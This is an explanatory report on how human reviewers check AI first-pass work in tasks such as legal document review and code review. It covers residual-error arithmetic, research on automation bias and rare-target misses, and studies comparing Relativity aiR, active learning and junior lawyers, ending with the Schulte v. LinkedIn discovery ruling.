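# Human Review of AI First-Pass Work in Professional Review Tasks

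## How review work changes when AI makes the first pass

Many professional jobs consist of judging a large batch of similar items one at a time. Lawyers sort a company's emails before a trial, radiologists read screening scans, and researchers sift abstracts for studies relevant to a question. The first pass is the initial judgment on every item. People used to make the first pass, but AI systems now often do it, and people check the results or handle only the items the system passes to them. The reliability of the outcome depends on which results people review and how they review them.

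Legal document review illustrates the change. In a lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents on certain subjects, and lawyers call a document responsive if it falls within the request. Suppose a company has 10,000 emails to review. When people make the first pass, junior lawyers open every email and mark it responsive or not, while senior lawyers re-read a portion of the marked emails and answer questions about the hard ones. Errors come from many people for different reasons. One junior may be tired and another may have misread one instruction, and a senior who re-reads a few dozen of each junior's decisions has a fair chance of finding out who has which problem. The juniors also learn to recognise unusual documents by reading thousands of ordinary ones.

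When AI makes the first pass, a language model marks all 10,000 emails using written instructions about what counts as responsive. The junior lawyer now does something closer to the senior's old job, reviewing emails with the model's answer already on the screen. A misunderstanding in the instructions affects every email it applies to, so mistakes tend to come in groups. A reviewer who spots one can look for the others, but if nobody does, the whole group may go uncorrected.

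### Four ways to divide the work

In the most cautious arrangement, a person checks every AI output, so any error can in principle be found. Which errors the checker finds depends largely on whether they read the original item or only the AI's answer. If the AI has summarized a contract, the checker can find a false statement (wrong content) by comparing it with the contract. But to find a clause that the summary should have mentioned and didn't (missing content), they have to read the contract afresh, which takes about as long as doing the work without AI.

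Exception handling takes less human work. A routing rule sends some items to a person, perhaps those with a low AI confidence score or those in a sensitive category, and the AI decides the rest. Reviewers can find errors in the items they receive, but not the errors the AI makes with high confidence on items that look ordinary. Because they get no feedback on the items the AI decides, they may not learn that such errors exist.

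Random sampling has nearly the opposite strengths. Every item has the same chance of selection, including those on which the AI was confident and wrong, so the sample gives an estimate of the error rate in the whole batch. Lawyers randomly sample the documents marked not relevant to estimate elusion, the share of those documents that are in fact relevant. But checkers can correct only the errors that appear in the sample, and a sample can easily miss rare ones. If a checker reads 500 items and finds no error, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the sample size, for 95% confidence) puts the true rate below about 0.6%. That still allows about 60 errors in 10,000 items, and the checker would not know from the sample if one of them was disastrous.

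In the remaining arrangement, a person judges every item before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI cannot sway that judgment, and the AI's answer then serves as a second check. Disagreements reveal errors by either one, but errors they both make stay hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 3%. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 770 items in 10,000 and both be wrong on only 15. Real mistakes are not independent, because a badly scanned or ambiguous document is hard for both, so the number of shared errors would be higher. Somebody also has to settle the 770 disagreements, and the person still reads every item, so organisations that adopt AI to cut costs have little reason to choose this arrangement.

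A firm can both route hard items to people and sample the items the AI has settled. The sample provides information that routing alone does not.

### Counting what is still wrong

Recall and precision are used wherever people search a batch of items. Recall is the share of relevant items that the search found, and precision is the share of items marked relevant that are relevant. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 documents are relevant, a prevalence (called richness in legal review) of 10%. If the AI marks 1,200 documents as relevant and 800 of those marks are correct, recall is 80% and precision is 67%. A person who checks only the 1,200 marked documents can remove the 400 false ones and raise precision to 100%. Recall stays at 80% because the other 200 relevant documents are among the 8,800 that nobody opens. Accuracy, the share of all documents marked correctly, can hide these misses. The AI in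 this example is 94% accurate, and if only 1% of documents were relevant, software that marked everything irrelevant would be 99% accurate but find no relevant documents.

For the workflow as a whole the useful figure is the residual error, the share of items still wrong after both the AI and the people have finished. Five quantities determine it. Let e be the AI's error rate, s the share of its errors that are routed to a person, q the share of all items routed, c the catch rate (the share of the AI's errors shown to reviewers that they correct) and f the rate at which reviewers wrongly reverse correct output. Then

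residual error = e(1 − s) + es(1 − c) + (q − es)f

The first term, e(1 − s), covers AI errors that no person reviews. The middle term covers AI errors that a person reviews but does not correct. The last term covers errors that reviewers introduce, since q − es is the share of items that reach a person although the AI had them right.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the AI is wrong on 3% of items. The routing rule sends 15% of items to reviewers, including 60% of the errors. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see and wrongly reverse 2% of the correct output. In a batch of 10,000, the AI makes 300 errors. Routing misses 120 of them, and reviewers miss 54 of the 180 they see. Reviewers also wrongly reverse about 26 of the 1,320 correct items they see, so about 200 items end up wrong. Even with a perfect catch rate (c) and no false reversals (f), 120 errors would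 remain, because neither c nor f appears in the first term. Better training or more time per item therefore can't reduce those 120 errors, and doing so requires a better routing rule or a better model.

The same invented error, catch and reversal rates give the following results for other arrangements.

| Arrangement (10,000 items) | Items a person reads | AI errors nobody sees | AI errors seen and missed | Correct items wrongly reversed | Wrong items in total |
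|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Random sample of 10% | 1,000 | 270 | 9 | 19 | 298 |
| Routing of 15%, capturing 60% of errors | 1,500 | 120 | 54 | 26 | 200 |
| Check of every item | 10,000 | 0 | 90 | 194 | 284 |

Checking everything gives worse results than checking 15% because reviewers can introduce errors into the 9,700 correct items. If a share p of a pile is wrong, reviewers fix a share pc of the pile and spoil a share (1 − p)f, so review helps only when p is greater than f/(c + f), here about 2.8%. In the routed pile, 12% of items are wrong, but only 1.4% of the rest are, so having these reviewers check the rest would do more harm than good. Reviewing the random sample corrects almost no errors, as expected, but reviewers' mistakes also distort the error rate measured from it. They would report errors in about 4% of the sample when the true rate is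 3%, and nearly half of the reported errors would be correct items wrongly marked as errors.

These results depend on treating all errors as equal, so that a missed cancer counts no more than an unnecessary follow-up scan. They also depend on the assumption that c and f are the same in every arrangement, but there are good reasons to think they differ.

### The work that is left for people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the classic argument that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, often the difficult ones. Operators also lose the routine work that kept them in practice.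 People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they build up this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge was no more hopeful about monitoring. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise tick a compulsory box in review software without paying attention to the work. A more basic problem is that if a plant has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear what standard the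 operator should use to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge ended her discussion of training by suggesting that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and some of it does not apply to review work. A plant operator has to take over a process while it is running, sometimes within seconds, whereas a lawyer can put a document aside and return to it later. The decay of manual skill, which is important in her account, has no obvious parallel in reading. Her points about knowledge and practice apply better. In the invented example, the 1,500 routed items are mostly the awkward ones, and a reviewer hired after the AI arrived has never read the 8,500 ordinary ones that show what normal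 looks like. Research on doctors who use AI during colonoscopy has begun to address whether professionals lose skill this way.

### Complacency and bias

People who supervise a machine may check it less because it has usually been right, which psychologists call automation complacency. They may also follow its recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. Researchers had typically treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A reviewer with a daily quota and a full inbox is in roughly that position.

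The resulting mistakes take two forms. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act on a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a lawyer passes over an unusual termination clause that the software left unmarked. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a lawyer accepts the mark "responsive" on an email although its date, plainly visible, lies outside the period in the request. Both lower the catch rate. Experimenters can measure commission by showing people wrong AI output and counting how often they follow it. Omission is harder to measure because someone has to know independently what the system failed to flag.

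A reviewer with other work to do can reasonably check a system that is right 97% of the time less closely than one that is right half the time. Checking less becomes harmful complacency when the reviewer misses errors that a sensible amount of attention would have caught. How much attention is sensible depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

### Rare errors

A good AI system makes few errors, so its reviewers are searching for something rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested how rarity alone affects search. Their observers looked for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These figures are from the summary in Fleck and Mitroff (2007), *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, which disputes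 the original explanation for the increase in misses.

Wolfe and his co-authors had proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" begin to give up each search too soon. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that observers often did see the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 young adults search for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothing and food, with a tool present in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as tools became rarer. Those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences among these three rates were not statistically significant. With ten people in each group, this is weak evidence that rarity had no effect, but the corrections are strong evidence that participants knew they had slipped. Fleck and Mitroff added that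 their observers answered in under three seconds, whereas radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an x-ray, so the result might have little relevance to medicine.

Later evidence went against them on that last point. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases together, half of them cancers. According to the trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. This is one modest study, but hasty key presses cannot easily explain the difference. Slowing people down did not help in the laboratory either. Wolfe's group tried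 seven remedies, and forcing slower responses was among the six that failed, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and offer another explanation in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

The best summary of the field is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It uses signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) from how much evidence the person wants before saying "present" (the criterion). Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the share of targets reported, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations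 of a normal curve. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without the correction key, average hits fell from 90% to 69% and false alarms from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools went from common to rare. Sensitivity stayed at about 3.7, while the criterion rose from 0.6 to 1.4. These estimates are rough because there were few false alarms, but Caruso and colleagues find the same pattern across the literature. When targets are rare, people become much more reluctant to say "present" (a standardised difference in criterion of 1.80), with no reliable change in sensitivity.

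This affects residual error because c and f fall together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers who check all 10,000 items grow reluctant to object, so that they catch 50% of the AI's errors instead of 70% and wrongly reverse 0.2% of correct output instead of 2%. The total number of wrong items drops from 284 to about 169, while the number of AI errors that get past review rises from 90 to 150. That is an improvement in a task where all mistakes are equally serious, but probably not in cancer screening.

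It is also unclear how far the effect extends to office work. Caruso and colleagues found it to be larger when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right, and reviewers of AI output seldom learn that, so laboratory studies may overstate it. Small studies also reported the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Several experiments in which people classified items without feedback found the reverse, with people broadening a category to include borderline cases as it became rare. A lawyer checking whether an AI has misread a contract is doing something between searching and classifying, so the visual search experiments can't show whether the lawyer might become too lenient or too strict.

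The kind of error matters as well as the overall rate. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers behave similarly, a catch rate measured on common errors is a poor guide to how well they would catch an error they have never seen.

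### More output for each reviewer

AI also changes how much there is to review. The fullest measurements come from software, where a programmer submits each code change as a pull request and a colleague normally reviews it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

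Total volume grew 3.1 times and the number of people acting as reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment held steady at around half. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. People's capacity for careful reading seems to have stayed the same, and the extra pull requests went through without it.

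Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that much of the old human review was unnecessary, though He and colleagues are cautious about that conclusion. Reverts form a smaller share when total volume grows, and they miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones that thin review would let through. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. The data are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the company was a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories.

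Wider surveys of code review show more mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that pull requests with traces of AI use got a human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and later fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that stayed active. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code received the least scrutiny, and their changes were approved faster than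 those of core members. The pattern was reversed for changes that people wrote without AI.

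## Legal document review: AI and human reviewers measured on the same documents

Legal document review has better measurements than code review, where reviewers seldom learn what they missed. This is because a party that hands over documents in a lawsuit may have to defend the completeness of its search, and researchers have compared people and computers on the same documents since at least 2010. The results are still easy to misread, because accuracy in this field means agreement with some person's judgment, and lawyers often disagree about which documents are responsive.

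### How each method works

Each method begins with a review protocol, in which senior lawyers explain what the other side has asked for. In manual review, junior or contract lawyers code, or mark, every document according to the protocol. Lawyers call this first-level review.

Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses software to choose which documents the team reads. In the form called continuous active learning (CAL), the software learns from reviewers' coding decisions and, after each one, re-ranks the unread documents to put those most likely to be responsive first. The team stops when the queue yields few responsive documents and treats the rest as not responsive. In the usual workflow, a person still approves every document that the party hands over. If a reviewer mistakenly codes a document as not responsive, that document drops out and the software learns to rank similar ones lower.

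Generative AI needs no coded examples. Lawyers turn the protocol into a prompt, and a language model applies it to the text of each document. *Beyond the Bar* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) tried this approach with GPT-4 in a live legal matter. Both recent studies below used aiR for Review, from the legal software company Relativity. Its prompt has boxes for a case overview, the people and organisations involved, unusual terms and the responsiveness criteria. The tool scores each document from 0 (junk) through 2 (borderline) to 4 (highly relevant), and usually cites the passages that support a positive score. Lawyers try the prompt on a small batch, read the documents where they disagree with the tool, and reword the prompt before running it on everything.

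### Early evidence

Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) compared computer classification with manual review on documents from a response to the US Department of Justice. Two new teams coded documents that an original team had already coded. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, report the teams' agreement as overlap, which is the number of documents that both reviewers call responsive divided by the number that at least one of them does. The new teams' overlaps with the original review were 0.163 and 0.158, meaning that each new team and the original team agreed on about 16 of every 100 documents that at least one of them called responsive.

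Grossman and Cormack argued in 2011 that technology-assisted review (TAR) could be more effective, as well as more efficient, than having people read everything. They used results from a 2009 public test of search methods on 569,034 emails, of which 0.3% to 1.5% were relevant, depending on the topic. The results ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision.

The first federal decision to approve TAR, in 2012, relied partly on studies like these, according to Keeling, Mangum and colleagues in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. They add that lawyers now commonly accept recall of 70–75%. A federal magistrate judge in California has since treated aiR as a form of TAR, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026).

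### A closed case, coded again

Keeling and his co-authors work at Redgrave LLP, a US law firm that specialises in electronic discovery and related fields. They published their own test of aiR in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). They used documents from a finished matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. After removing about 6% of the documents because they had no text, too little or too much, they drew a sample of 1,600, mainly emails and attachments, that lawyers had coded during the matter.

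The team tuned the prompt on two batches of 50 documents. In the first batch, the tool's decisions differed from the original lawyers' on six documents, and the project managers who settled the conflicts judged the tool correct on five. In the second batch, they judged it correct on four of ten conflicts. The tool was marking documents responsive just because they contained certain industry terms, so the team reworded the prompt.

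Two attorneys who had led the original review then split the 1,600 documents between them and coded each one afresh. Their coding served as the gold standard.

| aiR's answer | Documents | Responsive according to the two attorneys |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not responsive | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error (no answer) | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

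If only the first row counts as found, recall is 83.9% and precision is 84.7%. Readers may still see the earlier figures of 89% and 85%, which come from a pre-publication version by Keeling and colleagues. Counting the borderline documents as responsive raises recall to 96.2% and lowers precision to 58.4%, close to the 96% and 60% that the article cites from *Beyond the Bar*.

The table also shows that human review would help most on the 384 documents that the tool called borderline or could not process. They included 78 of the 90 responsive documents that the tool missed. Sending all 384 to human reviewers would give them a chance to catch 87% of the misses while reading 24% of the sample. They would not see the other 12 misses, which were among the 662 documents that the tool had confidently rejected.

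Keeling and colleagues conclude that the tool found responsive documents about as well as the original attorneys and produced fewer false positives. Their results table does not give comparable recall and precision figures for the attorneys, so readers cannot check how close the tool and the attorneys were. Each document also had only one gold-standard reader, so the study cannot show how often the two attorneys would have disagreed.

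The tool did less well at issue coding, in which reviewers tag each document with the specific issues it relates to. One issue concerned only the year 2023. The tool found all 17 documents on it but also flagged 76 others, because it could not read the dates stored in the files' metadata. Another issue depended largely on spreadsheets and charts. The tool tagged 23 documents for it and the lawyers tagged 57, with 13 tagged by both. Overall, the tool's tags differed from the original reviewers' on 380 of the 1,600 documents. The senior reviewers agreed entirely with the tool on 167 of these, entirely with the original reviewers on 126, and partly with each on 87.

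The AI did so poorly on a separate set of the company's workpapers that the team stopped after a small sample. Much of the workpapers' meaning was in cover pages stored as separate files, in linked documents, or in ticked boxes that are lost when software extracts the text. Human reviewers could see all of this, but a person who checks the AI's answer against the same extracted text would miss the same information.

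### The Redgrave case study

In June 2026 Redgrave published a larger comparison, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry papers, part of a collection of 1.4 million from the drug company Mallinckrodt. The standard was deliberately hard to meet. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document had to contain evidence of compliance with federal requirements, violation of them or reckless disregard for them, and that merely discussing opioids or sales did not qualify it.

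In one workflow, a conventional managed review, a 24-person team coded documents in the order chosen by Relativity's older active-learning software, and only documents the team approved counted as responsive. Cimplifi, the vendor that ran the review, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were in a study. In the other workflow, one lawyer wrote prompts for aiR, and every document aiR flagged counted as responsive. A subject-matter expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's results and judged 73 responsive.

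| Measured against the expert | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled documents marked responsive (out of 1,000) | 224 | 120 |
| Of those, responsive according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | about 1% | about 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

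The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages. Across the whole set, the managed review missed an estimated 1,200 documents that the expert would have called responsive, and aiR missed an estimated 400. The intervals are wide because recall was estimated from only 73 documents. For comparison, a worked example by Ahmadia and colleagues in the same issue of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy uses a sample large enough to contain 400.

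The managed review's quality check sampled the documents that the team had set aside and reported 100% recall, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a critical reading of the working paper. The check could not detect responsive documents that the reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Cameron adds that the Redgrave paper attributes the 64% to this team and set-up, and does not claim that active learning always performs so badly.

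The saving of 1,105 hours also leaves out some human work. Keeling writes that aiR would send more documents to people for possible review, and the 18 hours do not include that work. aiR flagged about 22% of the sample, or about 10,000 documents in the full set. The managed team spent between one and a half and two minutes on each document, depending on how many documents its hours cover. At that pace, reading everything aiR flagged would take another 250 to 330 hours. The total would still be far below the team's 1,123 hours, but the saving would be roughly 70% to 75%, not the advertised 98%. The extra reading would also change the recall.

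### Putting the same people behind the AI

Cormack and Grossman, both at the University of Waterloo, obtained the data from Redgrave and reanalysed them. Their main objection is that the two recall figures describe different tasks. In the managed review, a document had to pass two tests, selection by the software and approval by a junior lawyer, while in the aiR workflow it had to pass only one. They call the first arrangement filtered and the second unfiltered, and they calculated recall for both systems under each arrangement.

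| Recall against the expert | Every document the software selected | Only those the junior lawyers also approved |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 87.7% | 59.5% |
| Relativity's active learning | 97.2% | 64.4% |

When the same people review the documents each tool finds, aiR's recall is lower than the older software's, although the difference is well within sampling error. The junior lawyers had coded 34% of the documents that the expert called responsive as not responsive, so recall after their review could not exceed about 66%, however many documents the software found.

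Losses of this kind multiply. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) gives an example in which a search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, TAR finds 80% of those, and manual review accepts 75% of what TAR finds. Together the three steps keep 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75), much less than the weakest step alone. The Redgrave data fit this rule closely. aiR found 87.7% of the expert's documents and the juniors approved 66%, which gives a predicted 58%. The actual figure was 59.5%.

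The closeness of those two numbers suggests that aiR and the juniors mostly missed different documents. Of the expert's 73 documents, aiR missed 9 and the juniors missed 25, but only about four were the same. If the same documents had been hard for both, the filter would have removed few that aiR had found, and recall would have stayed near 66%. Handing over everything that either aiR or the juniors approved would have produced recall of about 94%, though with many more irrelevant documents. Human reviewers can recover documents the AI missed only if they can add to its selections, since vetoing selections can only increase the misses.

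By the expert's standard, the juniors would have wrongly reversed about a third of aiR's correct "responsive" calls, compared with 2% of the correct output reviewers saw in the first section's invented example. That figure and the 59.5% behind it call for caution because the juniors coded the documents without seeing aiR's answers, and Cormack and Grossman combined the two sets of decisions afterwards. Reviewers who saw aiR's score and reasons might well have rejected fewer documents, either because the reasons were good or because they deferred to aiR. They would probably also have accepted more of aiR's false positives.

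The original comparison is still useful to a law firm choosing between a managed review and an unfiltered AI review, because on these documents the AI review delivered more of what the firm's expert would want. But the reanalysis found that the difference in recall came from the human step, so the comparison does not show that generative AI was better than the older software at finding documents.

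Some of Cormack and Grossman's comparisons also make the older software look better than it is. Its 97.2% recall without the filter comes from selecting 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, or 76% of the collection. Selecting 76% at random would have given a recall of about 76%. Only about 9% of the documents the software selected would have been responsive by the expert's standard. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the software this way would most likely count as disproportionate because of the cost.

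Cormack and Grossman's stronger alternative to aiR is scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL). People code a sample, here 2,000 documents, and the trained model classifies the rest with no further human review. In 20 simulated runs that used the junior lawyers' existing decisions, S-CAL roughly matched aiR's recall and precision. It also estimates its own recall and precision at every cut-off, so lawyers can choose how many documents to accept. aiR offered only two usable cut-offs, with no calibrated way to choose between them. Coding 2,000 documents at the managed team's pace would take 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 hours for writing aiR's prompts. S-CAL then runs in seconds on ordinary hardware once the documents have been converted to numerical form. The cost of running aiR is unknown because Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use a subscription includes or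 what it charges beyond that.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cormack and Grossman developed CAL and S-CAL and wrote the 2011 article that made the case for TAR. Redgrave advises clients on document reviews, and Keeling said in Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field* that his team creates or tests generative AI applications, sometimes with vendors. He presented the results on Relativity's blog. In *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, Relativity promotes the study as independent under a headline about a 98% cut in review hours. Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant but sells AI-enabled review. It counts in Redgrave's favour that it shared the data, because outsiders could not otherwise have separated the effects of the software and the filter. The prompts remain confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the aiR half of the study.

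### Human error or a different reading of "responsive"

The juniors may have rejected the 34% by mistake, or they may have understood the request differently from the expert. Cormack and Grossman stress the second possibility. Overlap between the juniors and the expert was 0.322, near the top of the 0.158 to 0.350 range that Cormack and Grossman cite for earlier comparisons of professional reviewers, so by that standard they agreed fairly well.

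Those numbers imply a low ceiling on measured accuracy. If one reviewer is scored against another, with recall r and precision p, their overlap J satisfies

1/J = 1/r + 1/p − 1

If two reviewers mark the same number of documents responsive, an overlap of 0.350 means that each accepts only 52% of the documents the other marked. At an overlap of 0.158, the figure is 27%. A competent lawyer scored against another competent lawyer could therefore appear to miss about half of the responsive documents or more. The same limit affects any study that scores software against a single person, including studies of recall in research screening.

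The methods also rank differently when measured by overlap. At its more liberal setting, aiR reached 87.7% recall, but its overlap with the expert was 0.275, lower than the juniors' 0.322, because it flagged so many documents that he rejected. At its stricter setting, its overlap was 0.421, higher than the juniors' 0.322 and S-CAL's 0.361. Cormack and Grossman give little emphasis to the comparison with S-CAL, which favours aiR. All these differences are uncertain because the sample contained so few responsive documents.

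The published percentages imply that the juniors called about 124 of the 1,000 sampled documents responsive and the expert called 73, with 48 in common. A broader reading of the request cannot by itself explain the difference, because the juniors' 124 would then have included nearly all of the expert's 73. They left out 25 of those and added 76 others. They may have applied a test that was looser in some respects and tighter in others, which is plausible with a standard as intricate as "reckless disregard". They may also have made ordinary mistakes in both directions, working at under two minutes a document. Either explanation is consistent with the overlap figure.

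Reading the disputed documents is more informative. In the earlier Keeling study, senior reviewers examined the 380 disputes over issue tags and fully agreed with the original lawyers in only a third of them. This suggests that first-level coding contained many plain errors, at least by the standard of the people who had run the review. But the senior reviewers reread only the disputes on that task, so they didn't count any mistakes that the lawyers and the tool shared.

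The larger study partly tested the expert's own judgments. After his blind coding, he reviewed 151 documents again that he had called not responsive but aiR had flagged, this time with aiR's reasons and citations. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, six more to borderline. Keeling takes this as evidence that AI can help an expert find what he missed. Cameron replies that nobody can tell whether aiR's reasons were correct or merely persuasive, since no second expert judged the changes, and he sees automation bias in them. The evidence for bias is thin, because the expert kept his original view on 135 of the 151. Reviewers can also change their minds on a second reading without AI. Cormack and Grossman cite a state archivist whose own judgments at two different times overlapped by between 0.602 and 0.806. The study did not have the expert reread a comparison group of documents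 without aiR's reasons, so it cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of rereading.

Even if all ten changes were right, the comparison between the two workflows would hold. aiR would have found 74 of 83 responsive documents, or 89%, and the managed review between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten the juniors had approved. The changes matter more for the use of the expert's coding as the standard, because they imply that his blind coding missed at least 12% of the documents he later accepted as responsive. Cameron objects that the second look went in only one direction. Nobody showed the expert aiR's reasons for rejecting nine documents he had called responsive, and nobody rechecked the 767 documents that both had rejected.

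Cameron proposes running the test in both directions, with an independent expert above the first. A panel would also help. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* notes that the majority view of three independent assessors is more likely than any one assessor's view to match a further assessor's judgment. The panel would be most useful for reviewing the 25 documents that only the expert called responsive and the 76 that only the juniors did. If the panel sided with the expert on most of the 25, the human filter was discarding evidence. If it split on them, much of the gap between 88% and 59.5% would be a disagreement about what the request meant.

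## Schulte v. LinkedIn: AI makes the final call and people check samples

In the Redgrave comparison, every document aiR flagged counted as responsive without a lawyer's approval. LinkedIn chose much the same arrangement for a real lawsuit in 2026. Schulte v. LinkedIn is a class action filed in January 2022 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. LinkedIn Premium subscribers claim the company monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. After a proposed settlement failed to win preliminary approval in 2025, the case returned to discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange documents.

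ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* gives the fullest account of what followed. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings. It planned to run them on the files of 19 people, called custodians, and keep only the documents that matched. That left 204,444 documents for aiR. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn told them that it had not trained the software on any hand-coded examples, that aiR would make the final decision on whether each document was responsive, and that people would check samples from each of aiR's categories.

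The review could therefore miss a responsive document without anyone reading it, either because the document matched none of the search strings or because aiR rejected it. Samples from aiR's categories could reveal documents that aiR had wrongly rejected, but not those that the search strings had already removed.

Commentators differ on how new this was. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, describe traditional TAR as software that ranks documents for an attorney, who then decides. ComplexDiscovery notes that TAR software has for years excluded documents that no person read. Both descriptions fit the usual TAR workflow, in which the software's ranking excludes some documents unread but a person approves the ones that go to the other side. LinkedIn's plan had the software make both decisions, although lawyers may still have checked the responsive documents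 for privilege, which lets a party withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

### Three demands and three refusals

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three of the plaintiffs' demands about aiR in an order that she signed on June 30, 2026.

The plaintiffs wanted Beeler to stop LinkedIn from using search strings before aiR, because the strings might remove responsive documents that aiR would have found. She replied that courts had already allowed keyword searches before review software, and that the plaintiffs had not shown anything wrong with these 25 strings. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), which quotes the order at length, she added that their concern might have been justified if they had shown that the strings were too narrow. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and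 let the plaintiffs come back to her if they could not agree.

They also asked her to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of all 19 custodians. Two custodians had about 800 gigabytes between them, and the full set would have been several terabytes. Beeler found that the cost of processing, hosting and human review would be disproportionate. William Wallace Belt Jr. of Complete Discovery Source, a discovery services company, concluded that cheaper machine review had not gotten anyone a larger search. ComplexDiscovery reads the order more narrowly, as a decision about these volumes of data and the evidence in front of the judge.

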